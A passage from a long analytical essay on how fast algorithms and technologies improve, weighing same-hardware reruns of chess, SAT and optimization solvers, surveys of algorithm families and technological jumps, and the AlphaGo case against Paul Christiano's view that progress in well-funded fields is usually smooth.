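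hippke replied that the extra memory probably changed the estimated gap by less than a year, and later put the effect of table size at a few Elo points. That may well be right, but Christiano still wanted to see a test with historical amounts of memory. The speed of memory matters too. From the benchmarks hippke cited, a modern processor examined about 47 positions a second for each MIPS, and an old Pentium only about 20. The MIPS ratings had therefore made old computers look about twice as good at chess as they were.

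The other main objection was that games between versions of the same program may exaggerate progress. Successive versions share a lot of code, and a new version may be especially good at exploiting an older one's mistakes. The developers' figure of 631 points, from games between versions of Stockfish, is much larger than the 379 points on a list that includes many programs. Using the 379-point gap doesn't fully solve this problem, because the factor of 32 also comes from games between two versions of Stockfish. Christiano had suggested checking such results against a third program.

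### A time-leap challenge for SAT solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas.

On the old computer, the new solvers Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19 solved 106, 98 and 77 formulas. On the new computer, the old solvers siege, Grasp and zChaff solved 93, 76 and 71. The new solvers did slightly better on average, but each group solved 124 formulas when counting every formula that at least one of its three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

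They also ran the other two combinations:

| Solvers | Computer | Average number solved | Solved by at least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1999 | 53 | 87 |
| Old | 2019 | 80 | 124 |
| New | 1999 | 94 | 124 |
| New | 2019 | 191 | 198 |

On average, the new computer alone added 27 solved formulas and the new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. The combined gain may exceed the sum of the separate gains partly because the new solvers are adapted to modern machines. MapleSat19 solved the most formulas on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its designers had tuned it for modern hardware.

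The time limit could produce the same pattern without any adaptation. Suppose an old solver on an old computer takes 50,000 seconds to solve a formula, and better hardware and better software each make solving it ten times faster. Either improvement alone cuts the time to 5,000 seconds, which still exceeds the limit, while both together cut it to 500. A test set with many such formulas will make the combination look unusually powerful.

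The choice of formulas was sensible experimental design, but it also made a lopsided result less likely. Fichte and colleagues wanted formulas that were challenging but not completely out of reach for old solvers or old hardware. They rejected one collection because it was too easy for modern solvers, and they passed over the competition formulas because some of the newer ones were too large for the old computer.

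The main contest began after one of the biggest advances in SAT solving, since all three old solvers could already learn from contradictions. This technique was behind what SAT researchers call a revolution in the late 1990s. To show its effect, Fichte and colleagues ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, his simple backtracking solver solved 4 formulas and his learning solver solved 98. When another program simplified the formulas first, they solved 45 and 104.

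### Solvers for mathematical programming

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared two decades of software for linear programming and for mixed integer programming, where some quantities must be whole numbers. For each problem, they compared the best time by any solver from around 2001 with the best time by any from around 2020, running both on the same modern computer. They estimated the hardware gain separately by running old code on that computer and on a Pentium III.

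Hardware became about 20 times faster. Algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for mixed integer programming, so the combined speedups were about 180 and 1,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed 42 percent of the speedup in linear programming and 57 percent in mixed integer programming.

The factor of 50 comes only from the 105 of 339 mixed integer problems that both generations of solvers could finish within a day. On 149 of the 240 problems in the newest collection, every old solver failed to finish within 24 hours, even on the modern computer, while new solvers typically needed less than two minutes. Faster hardware would not have helped the old solvers much, since they took between two hours and a day on only 14 problems.

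Koch and colleagues chose not to combine these problems into one average, because the result would depend on the time limit. If they counted each unfinished problem as taking the full time limit, the average speedup was 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. With a heavy penalty for unfinished problems, it rose to 8,125. This may help explain why published figures for the field vary so much. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), for example, gives a range of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, from algorithms and hardware together.

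An individual problem usually goes from unsolvable to solved because of a better algorithm. Better algorithms and faster computers then steadily cut the solving time until the problem is easy. After that, nearly all gains come from hardware. An average over problems that both generations could solve leaves out the first step, which is the most abrupt.

The collections are selective too. People tend to contribute problems that were hard to solve, and developers tune their solvers on the collections. Both practices can exaggerate progress. But people avoid writing models that current solvers can't handle, so whole types of unsolved problem may be missing. Koch and colleagues also excluded problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours.

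The speedup on a single problem can be far from the average. Gurobi (2017), a company that sells solvers, listed a software speedup of 43,500 times for one production-planning model with about 1.6 million variables. A White House advisory report had used what appears to be the same example to illustrate progress in algorithms. This figure differs from the ninefold average partly because the two cover different periods. Most of the gain on that model came by 2003, and Gurobi reported little progress in linear programming algorithms after 2004.

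### Factoring records on the same processors

Computing times for factoring records are hard to compare because processors change between them. *Large-scale computations for PKC* (Thomé, 2024) gives about 1,500 core-years for RSA-768 and about 1,000 for RSA-240. The number field sieve formula predicts that RSA-240 should have needed about 2.2 times as much work as RSA-768. But a core from 2019 does more in a year than one from 2009, so these figures do not show how much the software improved.

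Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, thought a direct comparison with RSA-768 would mean very little. They ran a same-hardware test on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. A small example is finding which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The answer is the third power, 27, which is 6 more than 21. For large numbers, the best method is a version of the number field sieve.

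The previous record, from 2016, was for a 768-bit number, and the new one for a 795-bit number. The earlier team had spent about 4,000 core-years on sieving. Boudot and colleagues had access to identical processors and estimated that their software would need about 3,100 core-years on them for the larger number. They expected the new problem to be about 2.25 times harder, so their software was nearly three times as efficient.

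The researchers attributed the improvement to careful choice of settings and to techniques specialists had known for some time. This comparison is good evidence that software can improve substantially between records without a new mathematical idea. But it compares two teams on a single step of the discrete logarithm computation, and nobody ran the same test for factoring.

### Hanson's explanation

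Shortly before Grace published her report, the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms and hardware seemed to improve at such similar rates, given that large companies coordinate hardware development while many small groups work on algorithms. He suggested that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but cannot explore most of them on slow computers, so faster computers would let them find better algorithms sooner.

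He later added the possibility that people already know of better algorithms, but that these have too much overhead to be useful on small computers. People then switch to them when hardware improves, as they did when they replaced the quadratic sieve with the number field sieve. In such cases, researchers are adopting an existing algorithm rather than finding a new one.

Christiano's two matches could help distinguish these explanations. New programs should have little advantage on old hardware if programmers switched to algorithms suited to bigger computers, but they should win there too if faster computers helped researchers find generally better algorithms. In the SAT experiment, new solvers beat old ones on the 1999 computer by an average of 94 formulas to 53, so not all of the progress came from methods whose overhead is practical only on modern machines. But this doesn't show that researchers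 needed faster computers to discover the improvements.

Hanson proposed using the timing of hardware slowdowns to test whether hardware gains drive algorithmic progress. The speed of individual processors had begun to level off, but computers were still gaining processors that worked in parallel. If hardware gains drive algorithmic progress, it should slow for algorithms that run one step at a time and continue for parallel ones. It should also slow generally if parallel hardware stops improving.

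Koch and colleagues reported that the solvers they studied had mostly stopped gaining speed from hardware, while new releases still brought significant algorithmic improvements. This is some evidence against a close link between hardware progress and algorithmic progress, though algorithmic progress might slow only after a delay. A better test would be to run every year's solvers on one computer and check whether the gains between versions shrink after hardware progress slows.

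Selection may also explain part of the similarity. Hanson drew many of his examples from a draft of Grace's report, including the physics simulations selected to show gains from software. Reruns have a related problem, because experimenters need old programs that can still compete. When Rebel lost every game, hippke moved on to a closer pair.

### What reruns leave unchanged

Most of these experiments compare only two dates, so they show little about how smooth progress was. For instance, Stockfish 13 includes the neural network added in 2020, but the factor of 32 doesn't show how much of the gain came from that step. Finding out would require testing the versions in between.

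According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), successive commercial solvers for linear programming, run on fixed hardware, improved steadily for 21 years and faster than Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). Because the hardware was fixed, faster computers can't directly explain the steadiness, but averaging over many problems explains part of it. The head of Gurobi, which sells such solvers, designed the benchmark and carried out the analysis, so he had a commercial reason to show large gains.

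None of the experiments measures how much research went into the improvements, so they can't show the returns to research effort. Christiano offered a separate, smaller prize for an estimate of the total investment in chess programs.

Even a perfect rerun of chess programs would not address the objection of Christiano's critic, who objected to choosing chess in the first place. The method also narrows the choice of domains, because it requires an old program that still runs and does the same job well enough to compare. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* contrasts linear programming with image classification, where the measurements start from the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. They show how much less computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, but they leave out the advance that made this accuracy possible.

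## Surveys of algorithms and technologies, and how each drew its sample

One way to answer the criticism that a study picked convenient domains is to set a rule for finding cases and accept every case it yields. Three surveys did this with very different rules. Sherry and Thompson took algorithms from textbooks, AI Impacts asked people for technologies that might have had sudden jumps in progress, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere worked from a Wikipedia list.

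### Algorithms from 57 textbooks

In 2010, the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Their evidence was a production-planning model, apparently the same one that Gurobi later listed. Sherry and Thompson objected that this was a single example, and that nobody knew whether solvers for such models were typical.

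"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) drew its sample from textbooks. Sherry and Thompson compared the courses at 20 leading computer science departments and settled on 11 subfields, including cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They listed every problem that the textbook writers thought important enough to discuss, then excluded teaching puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi by requiring at least one research paper on each problem. This left 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms that solve the same problem.

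The rule doesn't require a long performance record or recent progress, so it keeps problems finished decades ago, which an analyst looking for long, steady records would skip.

### From steps to a yearly rate

The maximum subarray problem is to find which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest total. Suppose a shop's daily profits and losses over a week are 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, 6 and −3. The best run goes from the third day to the sixth and totals 11.

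The simplest method tries every first day with every last day and adds up the numbers in between, which takes about n³ steps for n numbers. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977 with this method and soon found a faster one. Michael Shamos improved on that by splitting the list into halves. In 1982, Jay Kadane found a method that goes through the list once, finding the best total for a run ending on each day. If the previous day's total is negative, the method starts a new run. In the example, the totals are 3, −2, 4, 6, 5, 11 and 8, and the largest, 11, is the answer.

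| Algorithm | Growth in steps | Steps for a million numbers | Gain over the previous algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest method, 1977 | n³ | 10¹⁸ | |
| Grenander | n² | 10¹² | 1,000,000 times |
| Shamos | n log n | 2 × 10⁷ | 50,000 times |
| Kadane, 1982 | n | 10⁶ | 20 times |

Sherry and Thompson convert such a history into a yearly rate with the formula

(steps for the first algorithm / steps for the best algorithm)^(1/t) − 1,

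where t is the number of years. For a million numbers, the ratio is 10¹². They appear to count all the years up to the end of their data, and the 42 years from 1977 to 2019 give a rate of 93 percent a year. But all of the improvement came in the first five years, when the rate was about 25,000 percent a year, and there has been none since. Nor can the growth in steps improve any further, because any method has to read every number at least once. The figure of 93 percent doesn't describe any actual period in the problem's history.

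The rate also depends on the size of the input:

| Size of input | Maximum subarray, yearly rate | Median family, yearly rate | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 93% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 168% | 28% | 43% |

The median doesn't show two large clusters of families. Nearly half of all families barely improved, even for large inputs, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Families in the fast cluster typically went from exponential time to polynomial time, where the work grows like n² or n³. One example is arranging items in a search tree to minimize the average lookup time. In 1971, Donald Knuth reduced this problem from exponential time to n³, and two other researchers reduced it to n log n the same year. Nobody has since found an exact method with slower growth.

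Algorithm families averaged only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. A family that needed about n³ steps had a 1.55 percent chance each year of moving down to n², an average wait of roughly 65 years. That move makes the algorithm a million times faster when n is one million.

Sherry and Thompson based their warning about case studies on the histories of four families, whose gains differed by orders of magnitude. Even a random sample of three families would include none of the fast-improving 14 percent about 64 percent of the time.

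The results do not depend much on how one groups the algorithms. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, used 128 families and found 13 percent in the fast cluster and the same three medians. But both versions used 57 textbooks chosen by the same rule, so the agreement does not show whether textbooks are a good source for the sample.

### What the textbook survey leaves out

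Sherry and Thompson count the steps an algorithm needs in the worst case. They count no improvement when an algorithm family moves from one exponential algorithm to a faster one, because large inputs remain out of reach. By this rule, SAT solving would have shown no progress in the decades they covered, although solvers for industrial formulas improved enormously. Counting steps this way can also exaggerate progress, since some algorithms with slow growth have so much overhead that nobody uses them. To check this, they reconstruct the full number of steps, including overhead, for 65 percent of the families, and find almost the same gains. They warn that the other families might differ, and give matrix multiplication as an example where the overhead matters.

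They also considered only exact algorithms. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, examined approximate ones, using a slightly enlarged version of the same sample with 118 problems. Finding a salesman's exact shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

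Approximation brought significant improvements for only about a fifth of the problems, and for any particular input size and tolerance for error, 85 to 90 percent had no noticeable speedup. The scale-dependent gains were mostly either negligible or enormous. Including approximate algorithms would therefore add some very large advances but change the result for the typical problem little. It would have more effect on the apparent timing of progress. Work on exact algorithms peaked in the 1970s, while work on approximation was still growing, so counting only exact algorithms makes recent progress look slower than it was.

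A survey's results also depend on what it measures. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) looked at the same 118 families in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* and found that nearly 80 percent had never improved in how their memory use grows with problem size. The first algorithm in many families already used little memory, which left little to improve. Only 14 percent of the papers that introduced the algorithms had analyzed memory, so Rome and colleagues worked out most of the figures themselves. An analyst who relied on published figures would have had data for only a small share of the algorithms.

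The same is true of speed in many families. Rome and colleagues cite work by Emily Liu and others that found that the number of steps already grew as slowly as possible in 64 percent of the surveyed algorithms, while Li and colleagues found this for around half of the problems. Many of the families that barely improved therefore probably had little or no room to improve from the start. A forecaster shouldn't read the first cluster as evidence that research on open problems usually fails.

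The samples in all of these studies depend on which problems textbook authors chose to include. Textbooks may favor problems whose algorithms improved dramatically, such as the maximum subarray problem, because students can compare a slow method with a fast one. They probably also neglect messy problems that can be improved only through long tinkering. Using books from each decade helps a little, because an author writing in the 1960s couldn't know which problems would later see improvement. A cleaner test would take only the problems in the early books and measure how much their algorithms improved afterward.

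### Ninety suspected jumps

AI Impacts set out to find jumps in progress and learn when they tend to occur. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected around ninety suggestions, many from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal conversations and a bounty for good examples, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then chose cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to collect. They avoided measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

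AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 would normally have taken 100 years but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

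*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) lists 38 trends in about 21 areas. Ten events produced large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor from 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear jumps.

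None of the ten was an algorithm. The two trends closest to AI were chess ratings and image recognition, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. The image recognition trend covered only two years of competition results before AlexNet, so it was a weak test.

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts calls its results "a loose upper bound" on how common such jumps are in similar technologies, because it had gone looking for them. That search is the main bias and does push the estimate up, but other parts of the procedure push it down. The researchers missed jumps that nobody recorded, studied some trends for only short periods, and could not count a jump without at least two earlier results to compare it with.

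The share also depends on whether one counts trends or areas, because AI Impacts often followed several measures in one area, such as the tallest building and the tallest freestanding structure. Nine of the 21 areas, or 43 percent, had a large, robust jump. The first non-stop transatlantic flight counts in two areas, as a record for carrying passengers and as one for carrying weapons. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count toward either record until one could fly far enough to cross the ocean. A narrower or broader measure could have shown steady progress over the same period.

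The size of some jumps depends on the curve the researcher fits to earlier progress. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship size to grow exponentially. Warships of the period had been growing faster than that, on a curve heading toward infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

How often AI Impacts found large jumps varied greatly with the kind of measure. It separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance, which roughly capture a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. Of the 16 trends in product features, 11 contained a large jump, while none of the six trends in performance did. With only six trends, the true share for performance could still be as high as about 40 percent. Chess ratings and solving times seem more like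 measures of performance, so the overall share of trends with a large jump, 32 percent, may be too high for them.

Even in this skewed collection, large, robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14 percent of the total progress in a trend. Still, Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed. She had thought they were rare because examples were hard to find, but good suggestions kept coming in, and the group found many jumps where it had expected none.

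### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere wanted a base rate, which AI Impacts had not tried to provide. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, because its editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He judged that 12 of the 50 technologies (24 percent) had made big jumps, including aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

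This approach let Sempere include technologies without good data. In *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, for example, he notes that comparing a cipher with the code-breaking of its time seems more natural than ranking it on an absolute scale. But including such cases makes the results depend heavily on one person's opinion, and Sempere thought his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many.

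Wikipedia's editors have their own biases, since they are more likely to write about a technology's history if it changed the world suddenly. Sempere also mentioned a possible bias toward familiar examples and ones from the English-speaking world. But the list also contains condoms, roller coasters, calendars and perpetual motion machines, which cannot have made any progress, so it is not the list an analyst would get by choosing cases for their performance records.

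To compare his results with AI Impacts' figures, Sempere guessed that a closer investigation would confirm a third of his 12 big jumps as large and robust. That would leave 4 technologies out of 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10 percent. He thought even this standard was too strict, since AI Impacts had not counted the steep fall it found in book prices after the invention of printing. The group considered the earlier trend too unclear to say whether the fall was a jump.

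A member of AI Impacts replied that the two projects looked at different stages of the same search. Sempere estimated how many ordinary technologies look like good candidates for a jump, while AI Impacts estimated how many good candidates turn out to have had one. The projects overlapped on eight technologies. Sempere marked seven as plausible big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust.

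Three out of seven is 43 percent, a little higher than the third that Sempere had assumed. Applying that rate to his 12 big jumps would give about 5 technologies out of 50. But the AI Impacts member thought the true rate for a single technology was probably much lower. Some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies, and a broad category is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare.

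Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to settle the matter. If the true share were 32 percent, finding two jumps among eight would be about as likely as finding three. He also divided his list into broad and narrow categories. Big jumps were equally common in both, at 24 percent. Medium jumps were more common in the broad categories, at 29 percent compared with 10 percent. This is some evidence against the objection, but it depends on his own judgments of how broad each category was and how large each jump was. The AI Impacts member had suggested checking some of his cases in more detail, which would be a better test.

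Sempere also estimated how often jumps happen. Among technologies with big jumps, excluding printing, the first jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. He therefore put the chance of a jump at about 1 percent a year for a technology that jumps at some point. Multiplying this by his 10 percent gives 0.1 percent a year for technologies in general.

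The rate of jumps in AI Impacts' trends also averaged 0.1 percent a year, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. AI Impacts' sample favored jumps, which raised its rate. Some of its trends also covered thousands of years of slow progress, which lowered the rate, whereas Sempere started his count in 1750 at the earliest.

### Technologies with measured rates

Other researchers have surveyed how quickly technologies improve, and some discuss the difficulty of including a fair range. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) says that finding a technology's rate of improvement used to take a lot of work and was nearly impossible for some technologies. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), researchers had found rates for 28 technologies, using 71 measures of performance. The rates ranged from 3 to 65 percent a year.

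The patent-based estimates by Singh and colleagues cover 97 percent of the US patent system, but some lie far outside the range of measured rates. The highest is about three and a half times the fastest measured rate, so it relies on their formula holding well beyond the evidence. Many of the estimates for software are among the highest, which makes them especially uncertain.

Their survey also can't show how smooth progress is. Singh and colleagues assume that every technology improves at a roughly constant percentage each year, because the measured ones do. But those are the technologies that people measured repeatedly over long periods, and jumps are most likely to be missing from that kind of sample. They fairly object to the other approach because lists of famous inventions tend to exaggerate the importance of single inventions, when much progress comes from a series of them. This bias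 could have affected both the suggestions AI Impacts received and Sempere's list.

### What the sampling rules explain

AI Impacts looked for jumps and found large, robust ones in 32 percent of its trends, while Sempere used a general list of technologies and estimated about 10 percent. One would expect a difference in this direction from their sampling rules, but it isn't good evidence of how much the rules matter. Sempere assumed that only a third of his big jumps would hold up, so his figure was bound to be below a third. He also judged whole technologies, while AI Impacts measured particular trends.

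Sampling explains less of the contrast between AI Impacts and Sherry and Thompson. Algorithms seem much jumpier than other technologies, but AI Impacts' method would have missed many of their largest improvements. In the maximum subarray problem, Grenander's millionfold improvement would not have counted, because only one earlier result existed. AI Impacts usually assumed exponential growth in unclear cases, and on that assumption the trend after Grenander was so steep that neither Shamos's nor Kadane's algorithm was ahead of it. The method would therefore have found no jumps, although the problem became a trillion times easier in five years. Knuth's improvement to search trees would not have counted either if the exponential-time algorithm was the only earlier result.

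Sherry and Thompson's measure leaves out the small refinements behind much of the progress in chess and SAT solving. Their survey supports Christiano's critic on one point, that the worst-case growth of most algorithms does not improve steadily. It doesn't show whether steady progress in practical performance is unusual, because they didn't measure practical performance. To find out, somebody would have to take problems from a list like theirs and run the programs people actually used to solve them.

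## Domains where progress jumped

Christiano knew of very few breakthroughs worth twenty orders of magnitude, the size his critic had mentioned, on problems anyone cared about at the time. The ones he knew of came before the problem mattered. If he is right, a sample that leaves out domains with such jumps may still be a fair guide to AI, because AI already matters a great deal.

### Why breakthroughs might come early

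Christiano argues that when a problem is obviously valuable, many people try many approaches to it, so somebody uses each easy improvement soon after it becomes possible. On a neglected problem, easy improvements can pile up for years until someone makes a serious attempt.

Suppose one useful idea becomes practical every year in each of two fields, and each idea raises performance by 10 percent. In the crowded field, someone uses each idea within the year, so performance rises 10 percent a year. In the neglected field, a lone programmer uses one idea every five years. After 20 years, the programmer has used 4 ideas and 16 remain unused. If a large team then uses all 16 at once, performance rises 4.6-fold, a gain that would have taken the programmer another 80 years.

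Christiano also thinks new methods usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In a small field, people may not pay attention to a new method until it beats the old one. In a big field, people notice it earlier and invest in it, so an observer can watch it catch up.

A commenter objected that these predictions depend on how a field is defined. Hardly anyone was building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers flew, but many people were working on flight using balloons and airships. A defender of the theory can always choose the narrower definition after the event and say that the field was uncrowded.

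Christiano replied that he would be surprised if a little-studied technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at something people cared about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. This claim is clearer, but broad measures average over many separate activities, so they would look fairly smooth even if effort made no difference.

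The reasoning can also be circular, because a breakthrough can make a problem important. Once a method works, the problem attracts money and researchers, so anyone who judges importance by later spending will find that nearly every breakthrough came before the problem was important. A fair test has to judge importance by the effort people were making before the breakthrough.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest historical case for Christiano, who treats them as the outer limit of what is plausible. Governments had cared about destructive power for centuries and were spending enormous sums on it. He noted that the Manhattan Project cost only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. Destructive power still jumped, because the bomb used a physical process that earlier explosives had not.

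### Go and the old trend

Go players offset differences in strength with handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. The weaker player gets roughly one stone for each rank of difference. Professionals have their own dan ranks, which are closer together in strength.

In 2013, Grace reported that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress varied from year to year. In one series of challenge matches against strong teenage players, the handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall at all during another three years.

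Her average also covers a major change of method. Early programs relied on handwritten rules. The best known, GnuGo, was stronger than only about a quarter of casual players, according to Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025). In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many partly random games from a position and concentrates on the moves that win most often. Programs using this method eventually beat about 90 percent of casual players.

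The change also gave programmers a use for faster computers. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* says that from about 2000 to 2006, extra processing power did little for Go programs, while chess programs could use it to search deeper. After 2006, programmers could split the search among many processors.

At the old rate of one stone a year, Go programs would have matched top professionals between 2015 and 2017, given a strength of 4 to 5.5 dan in 2012. The upper figure comes from a 2012 game in which the program Zen, with a four-stone handicap, beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional with the top rank of 9 dan. The site computer-go.info counts such a handicap as three and a half stones and treats a professional 9 dan as equal to an amateur 9 dan, which puts Zen at about 5.5 dan. One game is thin evidence, and Christiano's estimate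 for the programs of 2012 is 4 to 5 dan.

In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake people in four years. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage wrote that Yamashita's prediction was only one year off.

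AlphaGo's victory surprised experts, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone and had thought such a win was about a decade away. Progress had slowed just before AlphaGo. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap, the same handicap Zen had needed to beat another 9-dan professional a year earlier. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost a match without a handicap to an amateur 6 dan. A forecaster who started from 6 dan at the end of 2014 would have expected programs to match top professionals about three years later, and AlphaGo was less than two years ahead of that forecast.

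The bigger break from the trend came after AlphaGo had caught up with the best players. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) notes that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. In October 2017, five months after AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one used in that match. Under the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 360 points.

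In a 2021 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects much more abrupt progress, Christiano estimated the size of the whole jump. He put DeepMind's self-taught program about 3,200 Elo points above the best programs of 2012, and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. By that measure, the program had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware it used during games, and something more because games between related programs exaggerate differences. That left seven to nine years, but his best guess was about ten, up from five or six at the start of the discussion.

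Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring Go progress in stones because he thought someone might have searched afterwards for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph in stones dated from before AlphaGo, which answers the charge of hindsight. The choice of scale still matters, though. Go was roughly on trend by the date of victory over the best humans, but by Elo it was about a decade ahead within two years.

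Before AlphaGo, Go would have looked like another good example of steady progress, with 30 years and no jump. By the usual rule of thumb, that record suggests only that the chance of a jump is below about 10 percent a year, which is quite consistent with a jump in the next few years.

### How much of the jump was spending?

Grace found that individuals, pairs of programmers and university groups had written most Go programs. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people at Facebook developed its nearest rival.

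DeepMind also used far more hardware than earlier Go programs had. At one event in November 2014, programs ran on laptops with two processor cores. AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in its match against Fan Hui, according to computer-go.info. For the match against Lee Sedol, Modern Descartes gives about 700 GPUs, while Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, count 280 GPUs, 1,920 CPUs and 48 of Google's specialized chips. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, although Facebook's also ran on up to 64 GPUs.

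Brundage argued that people should therefore be somewhat less impressed by the jump. In DeepMind's own tests, more hardware alone took AlphaGo from a rating of about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength. With 48 CPUs and a single GPU, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Brundage thought AlphaGo probably had some advantage over earlier programs on equal hardware, but much less than the published comparison suggested.

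He also reported that about a year before the match, specialists in game-playing AI had met and generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. They had identified a neglected problem with room for a jump, which is the kind of prediction Christiano's theory should allow.

Other figures suggest that hardware explains less. Running AlphaGo on a cluster instead of a single machine added around 200 Elo points, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning. *performance trends in ai* (2017) notes that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware brought linear or smaller gains in Elo. Grace found that earlier programs gained about 100 points per doubling of hardware, with smaller gains as the hardware grew. Going from 36 CPUs to 1,920 is 5.7 doublings, which would be worth at most about 570 points if we ignore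 the GPUs, or two and a half stones at DeepMind's estimate of about 230 points per stone. Christiano credited extra computation during play with only one of the four or five stones between the programs of 2012 and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

DeepMind also put a great deal of design work and training computation into its program before any match began. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) calls both unprecedented, with thousands of specialized chips running for months. But a later version trained for only 40 days and played far better than the one that beat Lee Sedol, so better methods must have contributed a good deal to the improvement.

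Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power went with 246 more Elo points across many Go programs since 1990, and with 242 more in chess. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings but only 49 percent in Go. Computers and methods both improved over time, so comparisons like this tend to overstate the effect of computing power by including some gains from better methods. Even so, about half of the variation in Go ratings remains unexplained.

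Money and methods also depended on each other. A company that had bought a thousand processors for Go in 2004 would have gained little, because the Go programs of the time could not use them.

Even if spending explained the whole jump, an analyst with only the record of past results would not have predicted it. The explanation is more useful for judging which other fields could see a similar jump. A large company can easily afford fifty times the hardware of a hobbyist or a university group, but in a field where the largest projects already cost $100 million, fifty times as much would be $5 billion. This supports Christiano's view that big, well-funded fields have less room for jumps of this kind.

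Christiano's theory fits Go well if a problem "anyone cared about" means one that people were paid to work on, but poorly if it means one that people found interesting. Millions of people play Go, and AI researchers had treated it as a famous challenge since chess programs passed the best humans, but very few people had been paid to work on it.

### Image recognition in 2012

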